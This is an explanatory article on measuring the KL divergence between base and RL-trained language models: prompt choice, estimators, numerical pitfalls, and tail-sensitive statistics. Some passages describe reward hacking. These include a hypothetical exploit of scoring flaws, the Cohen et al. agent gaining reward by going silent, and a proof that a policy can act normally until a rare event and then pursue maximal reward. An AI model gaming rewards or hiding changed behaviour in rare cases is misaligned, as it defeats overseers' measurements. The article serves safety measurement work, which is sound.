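# How the measured distance between a base model and its RL-trained version depends on the prompts used

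## What the distance between a base model and its RL-trained version measures

Given a stretch of text, a large language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces a response by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text. Later stages adjust the same parameters, and one of them is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and an update makes the better-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether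 code passes a test or a maths answer is correct.

Researchers often report how far RL has moved a model as one number, the average KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the base model, meaning the model before the RL stage, and the RL-trained model. The average is taken over prompts, so a different set of prompts can give a very different number for the same two models. This matters to people who worry about AI safety because a small number seems to suggest that the model has largely kept the dispositions it took from human text.

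### The definition

Fix a prompt x, and write RL(y|x) and base(y|x) for the probabilities that the two models give to an output y. Then

KL(RL‖base) = Σ RL(y|x) · ln [ RL(y|x) / base(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows as the RL-trained model puts probability on outputs that were improbable under the base model. The other direction, KL(base‖RL), averages the opposite log ratio over the base model's outputs, so it is large when the RL-trained model has nearly stopped producing something the base model often wrote. Papers use "forward" and "reverse" for these two in conflicting ways, so it is safer to write the direction out.

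KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense because its two directions differ. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls "KL distance" a colloquial term for this reason. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a related measure that is symmetric. It is the average of KL(RL‖M) and KL(base‖M), where M is the average of the two models' probabilities. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

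At each position in a response, both models receive the same prefix (the prompt plus the response so far), and the per-token distance compares their next-token probabilities. The per-response distance is the expected sum of these per-token distances.

What researchers report is one further average, over prompts:

D(P) = Σ P(x) · KL( RL(·|x) ‖ base(·|x) ).

P is the prompt distribution, meaning the set of inputs and the weight each one gets. The definition of the distance includes P as well as the two models.

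A toy case shows how much it matters. Suppose only two tokens are possible. On prompt A the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and the RL-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. KL(RL‖base) is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats, while KL(base‖RL) is about 0.51. On prompt B the two models agree exactly. The mean depends on how often A turns up:

| Share of prompts that are A | Mean KL(RL‖base) | Mean KL(base‖RL) | Mean JS |
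|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The reported distance in the third row is one-fiftieth of that in the second, although neither model has changed. The two models still differ just as much on prompt A.

### The KL penalty and its Bayesian reading

KL also enters the training itself. In its usual form, which Lambert sets out, RL maximises

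expected reward − β · D(T),

where T is the distribution of training prompts and a fixed reference model stands in for the base. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure. In practice the model writes a response, both models score the tokens in it, and the difference in log probability serves as the estimate. Since the average runs over T, the objective contains no term for what happens on any other prompt. Behaviour elsewhere depends on how the update generalises.

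Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what this objective aims at. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, however varied the base model's writing was. With the penalty, the optimum is

RL*(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On prompt A above, the odds moved from 1:1 to 9:1, which is what the formula gives when the first token's reward exceeds the second's by about 2.2β. Halve β and the odds become 81:1. An output to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

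The formula describes an ideal that training only approximates, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet explain some patterns in real RLHF runs, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which analyzes the safety of models that work as predictors, adds that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping the run once the KL reaches a chosen threshold.

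Many recent RLVR runs have no KL penalty. In *Q&A 3* of his course, Lambert lists DAPO, Magistral and GLM-5 among the recipes that dropped it and DeepSeek-R1 among those that kept a version. The usual reason for dropping it is that a checked answer is harder to game than a learned model of human preferences. Even without the penalty, the model may not shift far, at least on prompts close to the task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) finds that, among the many solutions to a new task, RL on a model's own outputs is biased towards those with low KL from the starting model. The paper measures that KL on the new task's prompts.

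### The small-update argument

A related view is that RL reweights what the base model already does and adds little. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a common opinion among AI developers that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, teaches little that is fundamentally new and mainly elicits what is already there. For example, a pretrained model can write good code but often writes worse code because that is the more probable continuation. Post-training then elicits the good code. A stricter version of this view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of author is writing, and the trained model predicts text from the revised mixture of authors. If this is right, an AI assistant's character comes from the human and fictional characters in the pretraining text, and knowledge of people is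 a fair guide to it.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong because the evidence is mixed. In one experiment they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They also expect that much larger post-training runs will make models less like their pretrained base.

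Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues for the size premise by counting bits. In his made-up example, imitation of human text raises the chance of success at some task from practically nothing to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits of selection, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes 10. This reassures him only a little, because he expects further RLVR to dilute the niceness that comes from imitation, and he thinks it a bad sign if a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already produced visible misbehaviour. A commenter on the post argued that goals and reasoning habits may take very few bits to specify, so a total dominated by facts about the world is weak evidence about them. Another passed on a colleague's summary that post-trained models have low KL from their base on pretraining data, which is one particular P.

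### What a penalty leaves free

KL compares the probabilities that two models assign to text. A KL penalty strong enough to keep a model from producing gibberish can still allow a bad plan written in natural sentences. Suppose the base model reasons its way to exploiting a flaw in the scoring once in a thousand responses, and RL makes this nearly certain. The resulting KL is about ln 1000, or 6.9 nats per response, and most of it can fall on the few tokens where the reasoning turns toward the exploit. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.007 nats per token, and the prose may read as well as it did before.

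Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) produced something close to this experimentally in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They built an RL agent on Mixtral-8x7B, a purely pretrained model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, the unmodified model wrote the student's, and the agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, so they imposed a hard limit on KL(RL‖base) of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode.

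With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early by switching to empty replies. The student also stopped replying, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent a reliable middling reward. Further empty replies then added almost no KL, because the base model is also likely to produce an empty turn after a transcript full of them. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. Under the same total KL limit, longer conversations had a lower KL per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

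The paper also proves a general result for an idealised Bayesian predictor of human behaviour. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out simple actions that no human would actually take, so it gives them some probability, which an RL agent can amplify. A policy can therefore behave exactly like the predictor until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, then pursue near-maximal reward, while the total KL between them stays modest. The predictor in the proof is uncomputable, and the paper acknowledges that the systems it tested were too weak to show the full failure. Going silent in a chat is also far less serious than carrying out a catastrophic plan. Still, the experiment shows that a policy's behaviour can change obviously even under a tight KL limit against a pretrained model.

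### Which model is the base?

Marks and colleagues use "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. The reference model in a KL penalty has usually been trained further. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from example conversations to answer requests, but it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, has three stages: instruction tuning on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs of responses, and RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. The KL across the last stage can be small even if the first two stages changed the model a lot.

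The KL divergences of successive training stages also can't be added to get the total divergence from the pretrained model. Suppose a token's probability on some prompt goes from 0.5 in the pretrained model to 0.7 after instruction tuning and 0.9 after RL. The KL divergences for the two stages are 0.08 and 0.12 nats, which sum to 0.20, while the direct KL from the pretrained model is 0.37. A developer who resets the reference model at each stage can therefore report a small KL for every stage even if the final model is far from the pretrained one.

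The small-update argument is about dispositions from pretraining, so it should be tested with the distance between the RL-trained model and the pretrained model. A small distance from an instruction-tuned model supports a narrower claim, that this RL stage mostly preserved the instruction-tuned model's behaviour on the prompts used. A large distance from the pretrained model is hard to interpret, because much of it may reflect only that the model has learned to answer questions in a chat format.

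Even with the pretrained model as the base, the measured distance varies from prompt to prompt. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the request as if it were part of a code notebook, much as a pretrained model might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from its pretrained counterpart when it had to continue the user's side of a chat, which is far from what post-training prepares it to write. In the unfinished message, the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the outcome that selected the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its pretrained counterpart typically gave the two outcomes even odds across variants of this test, a difference that a sample of only cat-poem prompts would have missed.

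The four prompt distributions that matter most for judging such measurements are RL training prompts, ordinary user traffic, adversarial inputs designed to elicit bad behaviour, and long agentic rollouts, in which the model acts through tools and its earlier actions shape its later inputs. High-stakes prompts, the rare inputs on which a changed response could do serious harm, may carry almost no weight in an average over the first two. If they make up one prompt in a million, a shift of 10 nats on each adds 0.00001 nats to the mean. The small-update argument depends on whether such shifts occur, which an average this insensitive to them cannot show.

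## Choosing the prompts, the prefixes and the estimator

Measuring the distance between a base model and its RL-trained version takes five steps:

1. Fix the two models, along with the software and number format that run them.
2. Draw prompts.
3. Get responses to those prompts, from one of the models or from somewhere else.
4. Give both models the same prefix at every position in each response, and record their next-token probabilities.
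5. Combine the results across tokens, responses and prompts.

Each step involves choices that can change the result, and some easy mistakes produce a distance where RL changed nothing.

The first step, choosing the two models, depends mostly on the claim being tested. The small-update argument, for example, calls for a purely pretrained base. The two models also need the same vocabulary, because the comparison is made token by token. A later training stage may have added tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat, so the vocabularies are worth checking.

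For the second step, the safest plan is to sample each prompt distribution of interest separately and record the distance for every prompt. Anyone can then weight the prompts differently and recompute the average without rerunning the models, but reweighting cannot account for kinds of prompts that were never sampled.

A team that can generate 10,000 responses must also decide how to divide them among prompts. One response to each of 10,000 prompts usually gives the steadiest average, because results vary between prompts as well as between responses to the same prompt. With 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, the team has a 63% chance, on any one prompt, of seeing a behaviour that the model shows only 1% of the time on that prompt. Published studies differ widely in how many responses they use per prompt. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares pretrained models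 with their RLVR versions, uses 32 for each problem from AIME, a hard American maths competition. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, generated 4,000 for each of 512 film-review openings to measure how much an estimate varies from sample to sample.

### Who writes the prefixes

The prompts are only one of two distributions to choose. The other is the distribution of prefixes, which depends on who writes the responses.

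Suppose a response can open with either "Sure" or "Let me check". The base model opens with "Let me check" 1% of the time, and the RL-trained model does so 50% of the time. The two models give the same next-token predictions after "Sure", but their predictions after "Let me check" differ by 1 nat in either direction of KL. For the same prompts and models, the distance just after the opening therefore averages 0.5 nats over responses that the RL-trained model wrote and 0.01 nats over responses that the base model wrote.

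| Prefixes written by | What they are good for | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The RL-trained model | Seeing how unlikely the base model finds the new behaviour | Responses that RL has nearly eliminated |
| The base model | Seeing which old habits RL has suppressed | New behaviour that the base model would rarely begin |
| A third source, such as people or another model | Comparing many models on the same text, or in situations that neither would reach unaided | How often either model would get there |

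*Sparse but Critical* uses responses written by the RL-trained model to show how the base model would have to change to imitate it. The claim that post-trained models have low KL from their base on pretraining data relies on a third source of prefixes, text from web pages and books. KL can be low on that text and much higher on text that the RL-trained model writes.

RL-written prefixes go naturally with KL(RL‖base), and base-written ones with KL(base‖RL). At a single position, however, either direction of KL can be computed on any prefix. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) computed both directions on the same RL-written prefixes, so any gap between their two curves comes from the direction alone.

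Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, varied the prefixes and the KL direction together. They used RL to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an already instruction-tuned model, hallucinate less. They then computed KL(base‖RL) on base-written text and KL(RL‖base) on RL-written text. The averages were 0.0127 and 0.0151 nats per token for factual claims that a checker confirmed, and 0.0166 and 0.0187 for claims it could not confirm. The RL-written figure is higher both times, but the prefixes and the direction changed together, so we cannot tell which caused the difference. The differences are also small compared with the variation between responses, which had standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012.

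RL-written prefixes are the better starting point for the small-update argument, because a new disposition is most likely to appear in text that the RL-trained model writes. A second measurement on base-written prefixes is useful because it can detect dispositions that RL removed. For example, if RL had removed a habit of refusing some request, the refusals would appear mainly in the base model's responses.

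### From tokens to responses

The link between per-token and per-response distance is the chain rule. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log ratio for a whole response y to prompt x is a sum:

ln [ RL(y|x) / base(y|x) ] = Σₜ ln [ RL(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / base(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ],

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is the response before it. Now average both sides over responses that the RL-trained model writes. The left side becomes the per-response KL. For the term at position t, first hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which the RL-trained model also draws. That average is by definition the per-token KL at this prefix. Averaging over prefixes then gives

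KL(RL‖base) per response = Σₜ average over RL-written y₍<t₎ of KL( RL(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ base(·|x, y₍<t₎) ).

Responses of different lengths cause no trouble if the end-of-response marker counts as a token and every position after it contributes zero.

Per-token KL values add up, on average, to the per-response KL only if the prefixes come from the model whose outputs KL averages over. Summing KL(RL‖base) over the positions of base-written responses does not give the per-response KL in either direction. Per-token JS divergences do not add up to the per-response JS either. *Sparse but Critical* proves that an exact decomposition of JS needs a modified JS at each position, with weights that depend on how likely each model was to write the prefix. The plain per-token values can sum to more than ln 2, the maximum possible JS.

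The chain rule also shows why a per-token distance needs to be reported with a response length. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, 200 nats over a 20,000-token response, and still more over very long agentic rollouts. If RL makes a model write longer responses and the two models agree on the additional text, the per-token distance falls while the per-response distance stays the same.

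An "average per token" can mean either the average of the responses' means or the average over all tokens pooled together. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean distance of 0.1 nats, and another has 10,000 tokens with a mean of 0.001, so each totals 10 nats. Averaging the two means gives about 0.05 nats per token, while pooling all the tokens gives about 0.002. Prasad and colleagues averaged within each response first, and only over tokens in factual claims, so multiplying their figures by response length would not give a per-response distance.

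### Estimating the KL at each position

A full-vocabulary calculation computes the KL at a prefix by summing over every possible next token. Using only the token the model drew takes less compute. The simplest estimator of this kind is the log ratio, ln(RL/base), often called k1. It is unbiased because its average over tokens drawn from the RL-trained model is exactly KL(RL‖base). But it is negative whenever the base model gave the drawn token a higher probability than the RL-trained model did, and the mix of positive and negative terms makes it noisy.

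Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed an alternative, k3. Write r for base/RL, the ratio of the two probabilities of the drawn token. Then

k3 = (r − 1) − ln r.

The term r − 1 averages to zero over tokens sampled from the RL-trained model, provided that model gives some probability to everything the base model might write. So k3 has the same average as k1. Also, k3 is never negative, because ln r is at most r − 1. Schulman tested both estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the gap narrowed to 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

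On language models k3 can do much worse. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model already trained on film reviews and tuned it on preference data to write positive ones. They then estimated the per-response KL with one response per prompt:

| Estimator | Estimate in nats, ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Plain log ratio (k1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Full vocabulary at each prefix | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

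They trace the large spread of k3 to rare samples in which the tuned model still wrote a negative review. Such reviews were likely under the original model, so r was enormous. They attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing r.

k3 may also come out low because a sample misses rare tokens on which its value is very large. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability, and RL pushes the second one down to one in a million. The true KL(RL‖base) is about 0.69 nats. When the first token comes up, k1 returns 0.69 but k3 returns only 0.19. The second token comes up about once in a million draws, and k3 then returns about 500,000, which brings its average back to the right value. A sample of ordinary size will almost never include that draw, so the k3 average will almost always be less than a third of the true distance. This happens when RL has nearly eliminated something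 the base model often did, a change a safety researcher would want to know about.

The full-vocabulary calculation avoids the problem. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain log ratio. It needs no additional passes through the models, because each model computes a probability for every token anyway. Its main drawbacks are that it uses more memory and that many inference systems return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. When full probabilities are available, there is little reason to use anything else for a one-off measurement.

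The full-vocabulary calculation can still miss differences that appear only after a rare token. If the RL-trained model gives a token a probability of one in a thousand at some position and the base model gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 13.8, but the token adds only 0.014 nats to KL(RL‖base) there. Among 32 responses that reach this position, there is a 3% chance that any contains the token. If none does, the calculation counts the token itself but not what the RL-trained model would write next, because every later prefix comes from a response without the token. One remedy is to insert the token by hand and measure from there. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they fixed the first two tokens of a response and let the model continue.

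RL training software usually logs one of the sampled estimates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) points out that k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the KL but can give biased gradients, depending on where the KL term enters the training objective. The logged KL can therefore be accurate even when the penalty did not push the model in the intended direction.

### Truncated probabilities

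Models often generate text with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p, and then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. KL computed from these truncated probabilities can be infinite. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the RL-trained model gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The full KL(RL‖base) is 0.22 nats. With p = 0.7, truncation removes the third token from the base model's distribution, but that is the RL-trained model's most likely token, so the KL is infinite.

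*Sparse but Critical* mostly compares truncated probabilities at p = 0.7, which is partly why it uses JS, which stays finite. Truncating suits its aim of describing what the models do under those sampling settings. The overall pattern held when the team recomputed the divergences with estimates of the full probabilities, but the responses were still sampled at p = 0.7, so no prefix contained a token from the excluded tail. For rare behaviour, it is better to sample at temperature 1 without truncation and score the full probabilities. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) switches to these settings so that the sampling and scoring models are directly comparable.

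### Errors that look like a real change

A very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's RLHF Book course. Smaller errors are harder to spot because they produce plausible results.

A chat template wraps each message in markers that identify the speaker. A purely pretrained model may not have been trained on these markers, so part of the measured distance may come from its unfamiliarity with the format. It is better to give both models identical input, because giving each model the format that suits it means they receive different prefixes, which mixes the effect of the format with the effect of RL. It is also better to repeat the measurement in at least two formats, one of them plain text, such as a question followed by "Answer:". If the distance is much smaller in plain text, much of it depended on the template.

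Pretrained models can be very sensitive to such details. Wang and colleagues gave the pretrained Olmo-3-7B a set of unsafe requests and fixed how its responses began. With the same weights, 42.4% of responses were harmful when they began with a space, "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2% were when they began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Prasad and colleagues found a similar problem with benchmark scores. Their instruction-tuned base model had a published score of 83.8 on a maths test but scored 23.3 in their own setup, possibly because of differences in prompting, answer extraction or scoring. Their RL-trained model scored 23.0 in that same setup, so the setup changed the score far more than the RL did.

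A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Some chat templates insert a default one when the user supplies none, so two models can receive different inputs even though the researcher typed the same text. Researchers can detect this by comparing the token sequences that reach the two models. This also catches cases where software converts a response to text and then splits it into different tokens when converting it back.

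**Temperature.** Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If the software records one model's probabilities after this adjustment and the other's before it, identical models will appear to differ. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.975 and 0.025. The resulting KL is about 0.04 nats, more than twice any of the per-token averages that Prasad and colleagues found for real RL training.

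Many RL teams generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute probabilities for training with another. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) groups the causes into number precision, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and the order of addition. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) also notes that generation software often stores intermediate results in a compressed format.

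These differences are usually tiny on average but can be much larger at single tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small mean gap in log probability for a small Qwen model, but gaps of nearly 1 nat on extreme tokens. In one sentence from a larger Qwen model, the two programs gave the highest probability to different next words.

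The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. A rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses, and the difference spreads through the remaining layers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found differences tightly clustered around zero in an ordinary model, but a long tail of large ones in a mixture-of-experts model. It also found that the typical shift in a token's log odds was about the same however confident the model was. A shift of 0.5 raises a token's probability from 50% to 62%, but from 99.9% to only 99.94%. Numerical noise therefore shows up mostly where the model was uncertain, and a researcher could easily mistake it for RL changing close decisions.

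The simplest precaution is to score both models with the same program, number format and batch settings, whichever program generated the text. Making two different programs agree exactly is possible but takes more work. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes an RL run in which the KL between the generating and training copies of the same weights stayed above zero throughout. The KL dropped to zero when the team made the two programs' arithmetic match exactly.

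### Control pairs

In a control pair, both sides have the same weights, so RL cannot cause any distance between them. Running a few control pairs through the same pipeline shows how much of a result could come from the setup.

| Control pair | Source of any distance |
|---|---|
| Base model against itself, same input, scored twice | Arithmetic that varies between runs or batch sizes |
| Base model in the generating program against itself in the scoring program | Rounding, temperature settings and choice of sub-networks |
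| Base model with the chat template against itself with plain text | Sensitivity to format |
| RL-trained model with a system prompt against itself without one | Sensitivity to the system prompt |

The last two controls change the prompt, so the researcher attaches the same response to both versions of the prompt and compares the predictions at matching positions in the response. If the base model differs from itself by 0.05 nats per token when the template changes, a distance of 0.06 between the base and RL-trained models is weak evidence that RL did much. But subtracting one from the other to get 0.01 would be wrong, for the same reason that the KLs of successive training stages can't be added. Comparing the largest values as well as the averages is useful because numerical noise alone can produce extreme values at a few tokens.

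These controls guard against false alarms. To check for missed changes, a researcher needs a pair of models with a known difference. Amini and colleagues note that interpretability researchers already use KL to measure how much a prompt changes a single model's predictions, and the same idea works here. The researcher can give one copy of the base model a system prompt telling it to behave differently on one rare kind of request, then run the measurement with the planned prompts and number of responses, giving each copy its own system prompt. If the distance is no higher than with a harmless system prompt of similar length, the measurement would probably also miss a change of that kind and size caused by RL.

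## Choosing the summary statistic: what a small average can hide

The mean distance over a set of prompts can be small even if the RL-trained model behaves completely differently from the base model on rare prompts, or occasionally behaves very differently on common ones.

### Rare prompts

Suppose RL moves a model by 50 nats per response on 1 prompt in 10,000 and by 0.5 nats on every other prompt. The mean is

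0.9999 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 50 = 0.505 nats,

about 1% more than if the rare prompts had moved by 0.5 nats like the rest. Yet 50 nats is enough to make certain a response that the base model would write about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. A researcher who samples 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of drawing none of the rare ones, and then measures exactly 0.5.

A small mean does rule some things out. KL is never negative, so the prompts with a distance of at least t contribute at least t times their share to the mean, and no other prompt can cancel that contribution. This gives Markov's inequality:

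share of prompts with distance ≥ t is at most D(P) / t.

If the mean distance is 0.505 nats, the distance can reach 50 nats on at most about 1% of prompts. With a mean of 0.01 nats, it can reach 10 nats on at most 1 in 1,000 prompts. High-stakes prompts can easily make up a smaller share than that.

A second bound covers the mean on another prompt distribution, Q. Write d(x) for the distance on prompt x, and R for the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). Then

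D(Q) = Σ Q(x) · d(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · d(x) ≤ R · D(P).

If no prompt is more than R times as common in Q as in P, the mean on Q is at most R times the mean on P. This bound is useful when R is 3, but R can be much larger. If P is ordinary traffic and Q consists of the high-stakes prompts that make up 1 in 100,000 of it, in their usual proportions, then R is 100,000. A mean of 0.01 nats on ordinary traffic then allows a mean of up to 1,000 nats on the high-stakes prompts. Over a 500-token response that is 2 nats per token, more than a hundred times the averages that Prasad and colleagues found for real RL training. If Q includes prompts that never occur in P, R is infinite and there is no bound, so a mean over maths problems doesn't limit how much the model may have changed on requests to move money.

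An average over prefixes can also hide a large KL at one of them. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that no function of the average KL can bound the largest per-token KL. In their proof, the KL is 1 nat at one prefix, which occurs with probability p, and zero everywhere else. The average is then p nats, which can be arbitrarily small while the largest value stays at 1 nat.

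Li and colleagues need the largest value because they want to guarantee that each RL update improves the model, and that guarantee depends on the largest token-level gap between the copy that generates text and the copy being trained. Their method therefore excludes from training any sampled response in which any token's gap exceeds a limit. This check still covers only the prefixes that came up in sampling.

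### Rare responses to a single prompt

A small KL can also hide a large change on a single prompt, because KL is itself an average over responses. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response to some prompt once in a million attempts, and the RL-trained model does so once in a hundred. We can calculate the smallest KL(RL‖base) that this change requires.

We can sort all possible responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. By the chain rule, the full KL equals the KL between the two models' group probabilities plus the average KL within the groups. The within-group part is never negative, so the full KL is at least as large as the KL between the group probabilities. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing two models' outputs in the same way cannot increase the KL between them. Here, the processing reduces each response to its group label.

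Next, calculate the KL between the group probabilities:

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

A model can achieve this minimum. If RL multiplies the probability of every harmful response by 10,000 and that of every harmless one by about 0.99, the proportions within each group stay the same, so the within-group KL is zero. A 10,000-fold increase in harmful responses can therefore produce a KL of only 0.082 nats per response, or 0.00016 nats per token over 500 tokens. The KL is this small because the log ratio of 9.2 nats applies to only 1% of responses. The smallest per-token average that Prasad and colleagues reported was nearly 80 times larger.

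The cost rises steeply as the harmful response becomes common:

| Probability after RL, starting from one in a million | Least KL per response (nats) | Per token over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.00016 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.012 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.028 |

A small KL is therefore better evidence against a new common behaviour than against a new rare one. But even a 1% rate of harmful responses could be a disaster in a system that handles millions of requests.

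If a base model shows a behaviour with probability p, making that behaviour certain requires a distance of at least ln(1/p) nats. Cohen and colleagues gave their teaching agent a limit of 10 nats, enough to make certain any behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 episodes. They doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly say nothing in reply to a student's remarks even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from the human behaviour behind the pretraining text than from the base model, which imitates that behaviour. This matters for the small-update argument, which relies on closeness to the base model meaning closeness to human dispositions.

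### Statistics that follow the tail

KL(RL‖base) averages the log ratio, but a researcher could report its tail instead: the share of the RL-trained model's responses that RL made at least N times as likely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this share the coverage profile, and prove that

share with ratio ≥ N is at most KL / (ln N − 1), for N above e.

Markov's inequality does not apply directly, because the log ratio of a single response can be negative. Subtracting 1 from ln N corrects for this. In the example above, N = 10,000 and the KL is 0.082, so the bound is 1.0%. The true share of harmful responses is 1%, which is about the highest share possible at that KL.

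Chen and colleagues used the coverage profile to compare trained models with the distribution that produced their training data, not to compare models before and after RL. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL, which is a mean, improved steadily over training, while the coverage profile, which describes the tail, sometimes got worse.

Rényi divergences put more weight on large ratios. For an order α above 1, the definition is

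D_α(RL‖base) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ RL(y|x)^α · base(y|x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the log of the largest ratio, over all responses, of the RL-trained model's probability to the base model's. For a given pair of models, it never decreases as α increases.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, uses these divergences to limit how much one person's data can affect a program's output, but the mathematics holds for any two distributions. If D_α(RL‖base) is ε, then any set of responses with probability b under the base model has a probability of at most (e^ε · b)^((α−1)/α) under the RL-trained model. At infinite order, no response can become more than e^ε times as likely. The data-processing inequality also holds for every order from 1 to infinity, as *Concentrated Differential Privacy*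 (2016) records, so the two-group calculation works for all of them:

| Measure | Least distance if a response rises from one in a million to 1% | Limit on a one-in-a-million response when the distance is 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.08 nats | 1.2% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 nats | 0.11% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 8.7 nats | 0.0004% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 9.2 nats | 0.0001% |

A distance of 0.1 nats is therefore strong reassurance about rare responses at order 10 and very little at order 1.

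D_α(RL‖base) is poor at detecting responses that RL removes, whatever the order α. Suppose the base model adds a safety warning to 1% of its responses, and RL eliminates those responses while keeping the relative proportions of the others. Every order of D_α(RL‖base), including KL(RL‖base), gives a distance of 0.01 nats, but KL(base‖RL) is infinite.

KL has an advantage over total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. A model can stay within a small total variation limit while giving some probability to a response to which the base model gives zero probability, which would make KL(RL‖base) infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises reward under a total variation limit, only the reward-maximising actions become more likely. This holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy,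 and it is worrying if the highest rewards come from exploiting errors in the reward.

### How many samples each statistic needs

A statistic that depends on rare events is only useful if the sample contains them. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can reliably rank models by their KL or Rényi divergence from an unknown distribution, however large the sample. The proof uses two models that are nearly identical but swap the probabilities of two outcomes. Those outcomes can be too rare to appear in the sample and still determine which model is closer to the unknown distribution.

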